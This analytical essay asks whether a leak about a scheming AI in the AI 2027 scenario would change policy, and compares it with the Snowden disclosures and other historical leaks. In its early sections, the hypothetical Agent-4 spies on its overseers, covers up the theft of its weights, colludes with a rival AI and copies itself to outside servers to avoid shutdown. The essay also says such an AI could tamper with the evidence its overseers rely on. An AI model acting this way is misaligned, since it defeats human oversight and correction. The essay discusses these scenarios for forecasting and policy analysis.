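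This is a fair defence of the scenario as a story, but it concedes that a backlash before the leak, perhaps over jobs or datacenters, might delay AI more than the outrage over the memo does, even if none of the protesters had heard of misalignment.

### Is the slowdown ending too optimistic?

Max Harms thought it was a mistake to expect basically sane and predictable AI policy from the Trump administration. His objection matters most for the slowdown ending, in which the government takes over the AI projects of five companies, merges their leaders into OpenBrain and keeps the arrangement working. The AI 2027 team answered that the administration's policy varied wildly in quality, but that it sometimes took good advice, as when it had recently turned against letting China have Nvidia's H20 chips. But the administration allowed sales of the chips again in the summer of 2025.

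Harms also doubted that one American company would be so far ahead of the others. The team replied that most industries have a leader, and that when progress is very rapid, even a small lead in time becomes a large gap in ability. If Harms is right, close competitors would give OpenBrain another reason not to stop after a leak, but they could also have a model good enough to test Agent-4, as one of them does in the later scenario.

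AI 2027 says that its slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment and depends on luck and on "virtuous people winning power struggles". The team doesn't recommend following it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries, whereas the committee in the slowdown ending gets to superintelligence six months after its vote.

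### Would Agent-4 let this happen?

Wei Dai asked why Agent-4 doesn't fight back while OpenBrain locks its shared memory. Agent-4 knows the techniques for detecting misalignment, and because it runs the company's cybersecurity, it could read the researchers' discussions about having caught it.

Kokotajlo called this a good objection and said he had already considered it and decided not to change the story. He suggested that Agent-4 might be superhuman at AI research but not good enough at corporate politics to get the result it wants, or that the committee might decide in secret and act before Agent-4 finds out. He added that Agent-4 could try to escape or hack its way out earlier, but this would be extremely risky. If Agent-4 is good enough at politics to win the vote, the story leads to the race ending, so he said the objection may only show that the slowdown ending is less plausible.

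The last answer is the most convincing. Ten people can meet in secret, but someone then has to plan, write and test the software that locks the memory of half a million copies, and do it on a network that Agent-4 guards. This would be difficult even if the company hadn't handed most of its work to Agent-4.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* assumes that Agent-4 does resist. When OpenBrain's researchers circulate their memo at the end of September, Agent-4 realises it may not have long left at the company. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights and covers up the theft. The whistleblower leaks the memo on 10 October, and by the end of the month the President has ordered the shutdown. But by then Agent-4 has made an alliance with DeepCent's AI, and it soon sends more copies of itself to cloud servers and cryptocurrency farms around the world.

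In this version, the outrage leads to everything the concerned researchers could have asked for, but Agent-4 survives anyway. The leak comes too late because the memo has already circulated inside OpenBrain, where Agent-4 could find out about it. If OpenBrain had stopped using Agent-4 as soon as its researchers raised the alarm, Agent-4 would have had much less time to arrange an escape.

### Which ending is likelier

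The team didn't think the two endings were about equally likely, even though each follows a 6–4 vote. It wrote the race ending first, as the continuation that seemed most plausible. It then went back to the same point and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control. That ending took several attempts.

Neither ending is likely in all its details, including how ten fictional people vote. But there is a more general reason to expect companies to keep going. AI 2027 says in a footnote that most of the leading AI companies seem to be aiming for something like the race ending, except that they expect their AIs to be aligned. In private conversations, most people at these companies didn't seem to think they would need to slow down at all.

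## The Snowden disclosures: what changed and what did not

In June 2013, journalists began to publish secret documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. Of the two main programmes he exposed, the one that collected Americans' phone records in bulk no longer exists. The other still collects emails and messages on a vast scale, and the leak did little to change it. People often cite this as proof that even a spectacular leak achieves little. The leak in AI 2027 has more in common with the case of this second programme, which went badly for reformers.

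### Phone records and Section 702

The Guardian published the first story on 5 June. It reproduced a secret court order requiring part of the phone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls, including local ones. The records listed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a law Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215 let the FBI demand records relevant to an investigation. Officials argued that everyone's call records were relevant because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered.

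Analysts could start from one suspicious phone number and look at its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each person had 40 contacts and nobody appeared twice, a single number would lead to about 66,000 people.

A day later, the Guardian and the Washington Post revealed PRISM, which collects the content of communications under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The NSA selects foreigners abroad and requires companies such as Google and Microsoft to hand over these targets' emails and messages. Under the same section, it takes traffic from internet cables with the help of telecoms companies. A surveillance court approves the rules once a year, but not the individual targets. The NSA may not target Americans, but it gets an American's messages when that person writes to a target. The FBI can then search the collection for that American's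 messages without a warrant.

The two programmes had very different legal foundations. Section 702 came out of an earlier scandal over wiretapping, which became public in 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes how the Bush administration first sought court approval for that surveillance, found that the court's conditions made the process too slow, and got a new law from Congress in 2008. So Congress had voted openly for Section 702, even if few people knew how the NSA used it. The phone programme depended on a secret interpretation of a law with no mention of collecting everyone's records.

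Officials had also misled Congress about the phone programme. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and added, "not wittingly." Three months later, the Verizon order showed that his answer was false.

### The end of the phone programme

Soon after the disclosures, on 24 July 2013, the House of Representatives voted 217–205 against cutting off funding for the phone programme. If seven members had changed sides, the cut would have passed the House, but the Senate and President Obama would probably have blocked it. Officials defended the NSA by saying the newly revealed surveillance had helped to stop more than 50 terrorist plots.

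On 17 January 2014, Obama kept the phone programme but tightened its rules. Analysts now needed the surveillance court's approval for each search, except in an emergency, and could go only two steps from the starting number instead of three. In the example above, that cuts the number of people from 66,000 to about 1,600. Obama also said he wanted the government to stop holding the records. He could have ended the collection himself by not asking the court to renew it, but his administration kept asking for almost two more years.

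Six days after his speech, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could read the classified files, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone programme made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, and he wasn't planning an attack. The board split 3–2 over whether the programme was illegal and should end. AlterNet's *NSA Collected Data on Millions of Americans Just to Investigate 248 People* (2014) made a similar point in its headline, using figures the government released that June.

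The leak also let opponents challenge the surveillance in court. In February 2013, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the people suing couldn't show that the government, which kept its surveillance secret, had intercepted their communications. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer, and after the Guardian's story it could point to an order covering its own calls. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, a federal appeals court in New York ruled on 7 May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The court reasoned that if the whole country's phone records were "relevant" to an investigation, the word would exclude nothing. The judges didn't decide whether the programme also violated the Constitution, and they didn't order the NSA to stop, because Congress was about to vote.

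Congress had to vote because Section 215 was due to expire at the end of that month. If the law had been permanent, supporters of the programme could have won by doing nothing, but now they needed a majority to pass a new law. The Senate let the section lapse for a day and then passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 67 votes to 32. Obama signed it on 2 June 2015. The Act banned bulk collection under Section 215, left the records with the phone companies, and required the NSA to get a court order for records connected to a specific person or number. It also required the surveillance court to publish its important rulings in some form and let outside lawyers argue before it.

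The NSA kept collecting call records in bulk until the transition period ended on 29 November 2015. In 2014, civil libertarians had already doubted that such a change would end bulk collection in the ordinary sense, AlterNet reported. The new system could still produce a lot of records because each order covered a target's contacts and their contacts. In 2017, the NSA received more than 500 million call records, counting duplicates, from orders on only 40 targets.

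But the replacement didn't last either. It cost about $100 million and produced very little intelligence, and phone companies sent the NSA records it had no right to. The NSA suspended the programme in 2019 and deleted the records, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The legal authority expired in March 2020. Snowden didn't directly cause the suspension, but the 2015 reform had made the programme more cumbersome, and the official statistics made it easier to see how much data the NSA was collecting for so little intelligence.

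In September 2020, a federal appeals court in California ruled on the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver whom the programme had arguably helped to identify as a suspect. A jury had convicted him in 2013 of sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. The court held that the bulk collection had broken the law and might well have been unconstitutional. It also found that if officials had given the impression that phone records played an important part in his case, this was inconsistent with the classified evidence. That finding removed the programme's only claimed success, but the court upheld the convictions, and the programme had already ended.

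### Spying abroad, European courts and encryption

Obama issued a directive on signals intelligence, PPD-28, on the day of his January 2014 speech. It limited the use of information collected in bulk to six purposes, including fighting terrorism and espionage, and required agencies to give foreigners' personal information some of the protection that Americans' information gets. It did not stop bulk collection abroad. A president can revoke such a directive without Congress's approval, though Joe Biden instead replaced most of it with a stricter order in 2022.

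Biden's order was partly a response to Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who complained in 2013 that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the NSA could get it. The European Union's highest court agreed with him in October 2015 and struck down Safe Harbour, the agreement that thousands of companies used to send personal data to the United States. In July 2020 it agreed with him again and struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, partly because Section 702 gave Europeans too little protection and no effective way to complain. Biden then created a court to review such complaints, and the EU approved a third agreement in 2023. An EU court upheld that agreement in September 2025.

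European judges can forbid a company to export data, but they can't order the NSA to stop collecting it. Blocking exports made American surveillance expensive for American businesses, which put pressure on Washington. Europeans got a complaints procedure as a result, but the NSA continued collecting data.

Technology companies did more to limit surveillance than the courts did. In October 2013, the Washington Post reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA and its British partner were tapping the private links between Google's and Yahoo's datacenters. Both companies encrypted those links. In 2014, Apple began encrypting iPhones by default and said it couldn't decrypt them for the police. WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption for its billion users in April 2016, so that only the sender and recipient can read a message. That month, Clapper said the disclosures had sped up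 the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years.

Clapper meant this as a complaint, so it is fairly good evidence that the leak did the agencies some harm. But encrypting the links does not protect data from PRISM if the company itself can read it. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) infers from Apple's description of surveillance orders that the government could still demand photos, emails and cloud backups for which the company holds the keys. Even with end-to-end encryption, a company may know who contacted whom and when.

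### Section 702 since 2013

The privacy board also examined Section 702 and concluded in July 2014 that the core of the programme was legal and valuable, though it recommended some changes. Reformers had argued very effectively that the phone programme didn't work, but they have never had that argument against Section 702.

Congress renewed Section 702 for six years in January 2018 and, after a short extension, for two more in April 2024. Before the 2024 vote, an amendment to require a warrant for searches on Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Both renewals added rules for these searches, and since 2024 FBI staff have needed a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for most of them. The 2024 act also permanently banned the NSA from collecting messages that merely mention a target, according to the Congressional Research Service, though the NSA had already stopped doing this in 2017.

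The 2024 Act also extended the government's surveillance powers to cover information about the international drug trade, and the court approved a programme for this a year later. The Act also let the government compel help from almost any service provider with access to communications equipment, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, opposed this change and told Congress in January 2026 that it was "vastly expanding the potential reach" of the surveillance (Goitein, 2026).

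The number of targets almost quadrupled between 2013 and 2025, from 89,138 to 349,823 by ODNI's estimates, and rose 20% in the last year alone. This growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that Snowden's exposure restrained the programme, though it doesn't prove that the NSA has become less careful, since far more people use American internet services than in 2013.

By contrast, the FBI's reported searches for Americans' information fell 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The true fall may be smaller. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes a secret ruling, reported by the press in 2026, in which the surveillance court criticised agencies for using filters to find Americans' messages without recording this as a search.

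Most courts have agreed with the government that such searches don't need a warrant. According to *Section 702*, a defence of the programme by the Washington think tank CSIS, the surveillance court has held four times that searching data the government lawfully collected is not a new search under the Constitution. A federal court in New York disagreed in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* calls it the first court to do so, and the case is now on appeal.

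### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 was due to expire again in April 2026. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) describes how members of both parties held out for a warrant requirement, and how the House agreed in the middle of the night to extend it by only ten days. A further extension took the programme to June. On 29 April the House voted 235–191 to renew it until 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

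The final obstacle to renewing the law had little to do with Snowden. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that a three-year deal with moderate reforms seemed possible until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking Trump's opponents, as acting intelligence director. Democrats who normally support the agencies refused to renew the law with Pulte in charge, and it lapsed on 12 June.

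The surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force stay valid until they expire. The surveillance court had approved another year in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, who has since become intelligence director, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

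If Congress does nothing by March, the effect would be much larger, because the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the person was working for a foreign power. In 2013 it had 1,144 targets under such orders and 89,138 under Section 702, so it seems unlikely that it could get individual orders for 350,000. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to prepare an executive order that might fill the gap.

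Clayton, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress in November to restore the law before the new Democratic majorities take over in January. The leading Democrats on both intelligence committees agreed, but Wyden wanted major reforms first and said he had never felt so close to getting them (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Eighty civil rights groups urged the incoming majority to limit surveillance (Mother Jones, *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance*, 2026). As of mid-November, negotiators hadn't decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill.

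### What Americans thought

Americans never united against the NSA. Opinion moved against surveillance during the first eight months, but the results varied a lot with the wording.

| Poll | Subject of the question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew and Washington Post, June 2013 | tracking phone records under secret court orders to investigate terrorism | 56% | 41% |
| Gallup, June 2013 | compiling phone and internet records to investigate terrorism | 37% | 53% |
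| Pew, July 2013 | collecting phone and internet data to fight terrorism | 50% | 44% |
| Pew and USA Today, January 2014 | the same | 40% | 53% |
| CNN and ORC, May 2015 | renewing the law on collecting phone records | 61% | 36% |

The June 2013 polls took place within a few days of each other. Pew and the Washington Post mentioned court orders and asked only about phone records, while Gallup included internet communications and left out the courts. In May 2015, when CNN found a large majority for renewal, an ACLU poll found that 60% wanted Congress to change the Patriot Act to limit surveillance and 34% wanted to keep it as it was. The ACLU was campaigning for that change, so its poll deserves some suspicion, but a person could consistently support both renewal and new limits.

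People were also divided over Snowden. In June 2013, Pew found that 49% thought his leak served the public interest and 44% thought it harmed the public interest. By January 2014 the figures were 45% and 43%, but 56% wanted the government to prosecute him and 32% did not. Some people must therefore have thought both that the leak served the public interest and that he should be prosecuted. Adults under 30 were more sympathetic, and 57% of them said he had served the public interest. However, in a 2015 poll for the ACLU, 64% of Americans who had heard of him viewed him negatively.

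Most people did not change their behaviour. Pew reported in March 2015 that 87% of adults had heard of the surveillance programmes, and that about a third of these had taken at least one step to hide or protect their information from the government, such as changing privacy settings. The issue then faded. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes the Snowden affair as probably the last time surveillance powers were part of mainstream national discussion.

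Congress ended the phone programme without anything like a public consensus, because the expiry date, the appeals ruling and the board's findings gave reformers in both parties enough leverage. This is somewhat encouraging for OpenBrain's safety team, since it suggests that a leak can work even if most voters are thinking about something else.

### Reform, or a programme made lawful?

Jameel Jaffer, then a senior ACLU lawyer, called the USA FREEDOM Act the most important surveillance reform since 1978, but said it left many of the government's most intrusive powers untouched. Timothy Edgar, who had worked on privacy inside the intelligence agencies and the White House, was more positive. He argued that Snowden had forced the NSA to become more transparent and more protective of privacy.

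The evidence on transparency supports Edgar. Clapper wrote in *ODNI Releases Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* (2014) that he had approved the release of thousands of pages of documents since June 2013. ODNI has published statistics every year since, and critics now rely on them to show how much surveillance under Section 702 has grown.

In June 2015 Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, gave the best-known version of the view that the disclosures had changed little. He imagined being told in advance that after two years of scandal he would lose only the little phone programme, and that he could still get its records from the companies with a court order. "And this is it after two years? Cool!" he said. Justin Amash, the Republican congressman behind the 2013 attempt to cut the programme's funding, reached a similar conclusion as an opponent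 of the programme. He voted against the USA FREEDOM Act because he thought it gave large-scale collection a firmer legal basis than before.

Amash's objection looked strong in 2017, when the NSA was getting half a billion records a year, but not after 2020, when the authority was gone. Hayden was right that Section 215 mattered much less to the NSA than Section 702 did. But he was speaking before most people's messages were encrypted, and Clapper, who was still in office, sounded as though he had lost something.

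"Made lawful and kept" describes Section 702 better, though Congress had made it lawful before Snowden. *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* counts more than 50 reforms in the 2024 Act. Himes, the leading Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants the law renewed. Many of these reforms are real, and they probably explain much of the fall in FBI searches. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* quotes a letter from more than two dozen groups listing earlier abuses, including searches on protesters, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. But nearly all of the reforms protect Americans. For foreigners abroad, who can't vote in US elections, the main change since 2013 is that the NSA has four times as many targets.

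### The NSA's documents and OpenBrain's memo

Snowden's documents proved that the programmes existed. Clapper confirmed the phone collection within a day, and people then argued about whether it was legal and useful. The OpenBrain memo is just as authentic, but it offers only indirect evidence that Agent-4 has a hidden motive. Judges could compare the Verizon order with the text of Section 215, but they have no similar way to determine what Agent-4 wants.

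The memo is more like the dispute over whether the phone records had stopped any attacks, which the leaked documents alone couldn't settle. The privacy board settled it because its members could read the case files, and nobody has suggested that the phone database was editing them. At OpenBrain, the AI under suspicion could do exactly that. A board like the one from 2014 would need its own experts and isolated copies of Agent-4, which is roughly what OpenBrain provides in the slowdown ending. (The real board lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democratic members.)

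Snowden also had far more material. When interest faded, journalists could publish another story, such as the one in October 2013 about the NSA monitoring Angela Merkel's phone. Officials had to be careful about what they denied, because the next document might contradict them. OpenBrain's whistleblower has one memo, perhaps with some evaluations, so journalists have nothing left to publish after the first story.

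In both cases, officials cite a foreign threat, terrorism in 2013 and DeepCent in October 2027. The argument failed for the phone records once people with access to the files had checked it, and the NSA gave up a database that had helped to find one taxi driver. The same argument has worked for Section 702, which the government says contributes to more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing. Agent-4 is far closer to Section 702 in this respect, because nobody at OpenBrain doubts that it is useful, and officials would lose their best AI by giving it up.

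Officials also offer oversight instead of a shutdown. Obama's new rules in January 2014 let the phone programme continue, much as the Oversight Committee and extra safety training let OpenBrain continue with Agent-4. For phone records, the compromise turned out to be a step towards abolition. Congress had time to study the board's report and wait for the courts, and the programme was no harder to stop in 2015 than in 2013. Agent-4 needs about a month to produce a successor that serves it, so if oversight begins with a compromise, as it did in 2014, there may be no chance to correct it later.

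Agent-4 also has no expiry date. Section 215 expired in 2015 and Section 702 in 2026 because supporters couldn't get a new law through Congress in time, so disagreement was enough to end the programmes' legal authority, at least formally. In the scenario, OpenBrain doesn't need a vote in Congress to keep using Agent-4, so disagreement helps Agent-4 stay in use.

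## Leaks that changed policy and leaks that did not

The Snowden disclosures ended one programme and left another almost unchanged, so they alone can't show what makes a leak change policy. Other famous leaks had outcomes ranging from a $206 billion settlement to a law that authorised much of what newspapers had exposed. Two ideas from political science, neither specifically about leaks, help to explain the difference. One is about how long the public stays alarmed, and the other is about how legislators find out that something is wrong.

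### How long alarm lasts

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that Americans rarely pay close attention to one domestic problem for long, even if nobody has solved it. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. Experts are worried, but the public isn't. The problem is often at its worst.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that someone can fix the problem quickly.
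3. People realise that the solution would cost a lot, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people want to drive.
4. Some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject and some get bored. Another problem is usually entering its second stage by then.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes from the second stage mostly survive.

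Downs thought this cycle happens only to problems that hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, while the arrangements behind them benefit a majority or a powerful group. The problems also have to be dull, or become dull once the dramatic pictures stop. Agent-4 fits this description only partly. Powerful people benefit from it, but in October 2027 it hasn't visibly hurt anyone, and a scheming AI isn't a dull subject.

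The cycle is also too slow to explain the committee's decision. When the ten members vote to keep using Agent-4, the public is still in the second stage, alarm. But the members have in effect reached the third stage, because within days OpenBrain's less concerned staff tell them that stopping would give up the lead over China.

An objection to Downs is that a government can act before people lose interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) notes that he doesn't make clear whether the public discovers the cost before or after the government responds. If the public discovers it afterwards, an agency with a budget and staff already exists, and it won't close just because voters lose interest. Peters and Hogwood counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In five policy areas that had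 peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

Peters and Hogwood also compared these changes with answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem, which AI 2027 uses too. Public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade in seven of the twelve policy areas they could compare. In four others, activity peaked a decade later. This is some evidence that governments respond to public concern, but a decade is a coarse unit, and a new agency isn't necessarily useful. In the scenario, the Oversight Committee outlasts the outrage in both endings, and in one of them it votes to keep Agent-4 running.

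Downs's own example, the environment, also doesn't fully fit his argument. According to Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*, people largely stopped naming pollution when pollsters asked about the biggest problems, but they continued to support protecting the environment.

### Who raises the alarm, and who answers it

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to supervise the executive branch. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of agency activity for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

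McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reason to prefer fire alarms, because other people do most of the searching and legislators can spend their time on complaints that some voter cares about. Congress may therefore have more control over an agency than its infrequent inspections suggest. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson 2003) reports that Joel Aberbach later found patrols had become more common than responses to alarms, at least in domestic policy.

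A leak to a newspaper also alerts Congress through an outsider, but without any procedure for checking the complaint. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, objected that people who raise alarms usually have an interest in the decision, so legislators can't automatically believe them. Drawing on a model by Arthur Lupia and McCubbins, she listed some reasons to trust a source: the source sacrifices something to raise the alarm, would face a penalty for lying, or is known to want what Congress wants. OpenBrain's whistleblower risks a career and perhaps prison, which gives legislators good reason to think the person is sincere, though even a sincere researcher can misread a noisy probe.

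Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to complain, also works badly when they can't see what is happening. Zegart argued in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that secret intelligence work interests few voters and only weak interest groups. Of 25,189 groups in a 2008 directory, only about 4% dealt with foreign policy. Members of Congress also have little reason to become experts, and just two of the 535 members had ever worked in an intelligence agency. OpenBrain's internal use of AI is similarly hidden. The public might have a lot to complain about, but it doesn't know that Agent-4 exists.

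Even a widely publicized leak needs someone to act on it. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that political scientists knew far less about why individual legislators decide to intervene than about the rules that let them. Some legislators prefer not to hear about problems. Johnson recounts that when the CIA's director tried to brief Senator John Stennis on operations abroad in 1973, Stennis replied, "No, no, my boy, don't tell me."

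### The FBI files, 1971

On 8 March 1971, eight opponents of the Vietnam War broke into the FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania. They suspected that the FBI was spying on the peace and civil rights movements, and they left with about 1,000 pages of evidence. They sent copies to Senator George McGovern, a congressman and three newspapers. McGovern condemned the burglary. The New York Times and the Los Angeles Times alerted the FBI, and only the Washington Post published the story, according to MuckRock's *Remembering the burglary that broke COINTELPRO*.

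The Post ran the story on its front page on 24 March, according to Byeon's interview with Betty Medsger, who wrote it. The files revealed sweeping surveillance of Black Americans and advice to agents on making activists more paranoid. One page had a routing slip marked COINTELPRO, the name of a secret FBI campaign to disrupt and discredit political groups. On 28 April, seven weeks after the burglary, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover formally ended the campaign. Today in Civil Liberties History notes that doubts remained about whether the illegal activities had really stopped.

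The Attorney General and Congress could have done much more, but for years they didn't. Some members of Congress called for an inquiry, and then "things slowed down", as the journalist Seth Rosenfeld put it in a conversation reported by KQED. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued for the records behind the unexplained word and exposed COINTELPRO in December 1973. The Justice Department began to investigate only in 1974, and the Church Committee later found that it had agreed to rely on summaries written by the FBI. (In the race ending, the Oversight Committee similarly depends on evidence that Agent-5 has arranged.)

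The breakthrough came from another story, Seymour Hersh's report in the New York Times on 22 December 1974 that the CIA had spied on anti-war activists. The next month the Senate voted 82–4 to create the Church Committee, which interviewed some 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents in 16 months. Midway through, the murder of a CIA station chief in Athens drew public attention away from the abuses, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. But the committee already had its staff and documents, and it kept going. Congress created permanent intelligence committees, and in October 1978, more than seven and a half years after the burglary, it passed the surveillance law FISA, which required warrants from a special court for national security wiretaps.

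### The Pentagon Papers, 1971

Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst, copied a secret Defense Department history of American decisions about Vietnam. Its roughly 7,000 pages showed that several administrations had widened the war while misleading the public about it. KQED reports that he first took the papers to four senators and turned to journalists when none would make them public. The New York Times began publishing on 13 June 1971. The government got a court order to stop it, but on 30 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers.

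The Pentagon Papers leak led to a major victory for press freedom within 17 days. It had much less effect on the war, which Congress could have stopped funding and President Nixon could have ended sooner. The leaked history stopped in 1968, before Nixon took office, so the lies it exposed were those of earlier administrations. Nixon had been withdrawing troops since 1969. In a Gallup poll the month before publication, 61% of Americans already said that sending troops had been a mistake. That autumn, Congress declared it national policy to set a date for withdrawal. Nixon signed the bill but announced that this section didn't bind him. The last combat troops left in March 1973 after a peace agreement, and a ban on funding further combat took effect that August.

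The Pentagon Papers leak had its largest effect through Nixon's reaction. His staff set up a secret unit to stop leaks, and the unit burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. A judge dismissed the charges against Ellsberg in 1973 because of this and other government misconduct. Two of the men behind that burglary also organised the Watergate break-in, which led to Nixon's resignation in 1974. A government can evidently damage itself more by fighting a leak than the leak itself would have done. The White House in AI 2027 is more careful, and responds to the leaked memo by announcing oversight.

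### The tobacco documents, 1994

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of its papers. In spring 1994 the copies reached journalists, members of Congress and Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in California. In one memo from 1963, the company's top lawyer had written that Brown & Williamson was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". Weeks before the first stories, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

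Congress never passed a law in response while the cases were going on, and a large tobacco bill failed in the Senate in June 1998. The states' attorneys general went to court instead. They argued that their states had paid to treat sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and that the companies should pay them back. Juries had often blamed smokers for choosing to smoke, but nobody could say that about a state. Mississippi sued first, in May 1994. On 23 November 1998, four and a half years later, the largest companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. They also agreed to stop using billboards and cartoons in their advertising. (The other four states had already settled separately.)

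This is the clearest success of the five, but the companies raised their prices to cover the cost and kept selling cigarettes. Smoking had also been a public issue for decades. *A linear approach to issue attention* (2013) contrasts Downs's cycle with the view of Rogan Kersh and James Morone, who think attention can build step by step towards extensive government action, as it did with tobacco. Doctors had already established that smoking kills, and the leak added evidence of what a company had known. OpenBrain's safety team has no similar body of research to support it.

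### Warrantless wiretapping, 2005

In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept communications between people in the United States and people abroad without court approval, as E-International Relations describes. James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of the New York Times learned of this before the presidential election of November 2004. Their editors held the story for about a year after the White House argued that publishing it would harm national security. It appeared on 16 December 2005, after Bush had won a second term.

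Bush confirmed and defended the programme the next day. FISA, the law that followed the Church Committee, seemed to forbid this kind of surveillance. A federal judge ruled against the programme in August 2006, but an appeals court threw the case out a year later because the people suing couldn't show that the NSA had intercepted their communications.

That left Congress, where Democrats, many of whom had attacked the programme, controlled both houses from January 2007. In July 2008, two years and seven months after the story, Congress passed the law that contains Section 702. It authorised much of what the NSA had been doing and protected the phone companies that had helped from lawsuits. Reformers did get some rules, including a requirement for a court order to target Americans abroad, but Congress mostly responded to surveillance that had exceeded the law by making it legal.

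### The Facebook documents, 2021

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal began a series based on thousands of pages that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before she left Facebook. In one slide, the company's researchers wrote that its Instagram app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure referred to girls who already had such issues. It added that on eleven other problems, such as loneliness, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

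Haugen also gave documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and testified in the Senate on 5 October. Facebook reacted fastest, pausing its plans for a version of Instagram for children within two weeks of the first story. This was a small concession because the product hadn't been released.

Congress could have regulated the products that people were already using. Senators from both parties praised Haugen, and in July 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for a bill on children's safety online, but that Congress ended without a House vote on it. Thirty-three states jointly sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in October 2023, more than two years after the leak. Their suit resembled the tobacco cases, but the harm was harder to prove.

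### Five conditions

The table compares the leaks on five conditions that probably matter. "Enough time" means the authorities could still do something useful once they were ready to act.

| Leak | Clear proof | Broken law | Identifiable victims | Body with power and motive | Enough time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI files, 1971 | yes | yes, as later inquiries showed | yes | only from about 1975 | yes | FISA, after 7½ years |
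| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | yes | not clearly | yes, but of the war itself | power, too little motive | yes | little change to the war |
| Tobacco, 1994 | yes | arguably | yes | yes, the states | yes | settlement, after 4½ years |
| Wiretapping, 2005 | yes | probably | none who could prove it | power, little motive to stop it | yes | much of it authorised, after 2½ years |
| Facebook, 2021 | partly | disputed | as a group | divided | yes | lawsuits, no House vote by the end of 2024 |
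| AI 2027 memo | no | none obvious | none yet | power, divided motive | no | a 6–4 vote, either way |

Four of the five real leaks had clear proof, so proof doesn't distinguish the leaks that changed policy from those that did not. The Facebook entry is "partly" because the slides were authentic, but teenagers' own reports can't establish what Instagram had done to them. This leak is the closest match to the OpenBrain memo, because in both cases a company's own researchers describe a worrying pattern and the company can point to the uncertainty in their work. The memo is even weaker evidence, since AI 2027 specifies that there is "no smoking gun".

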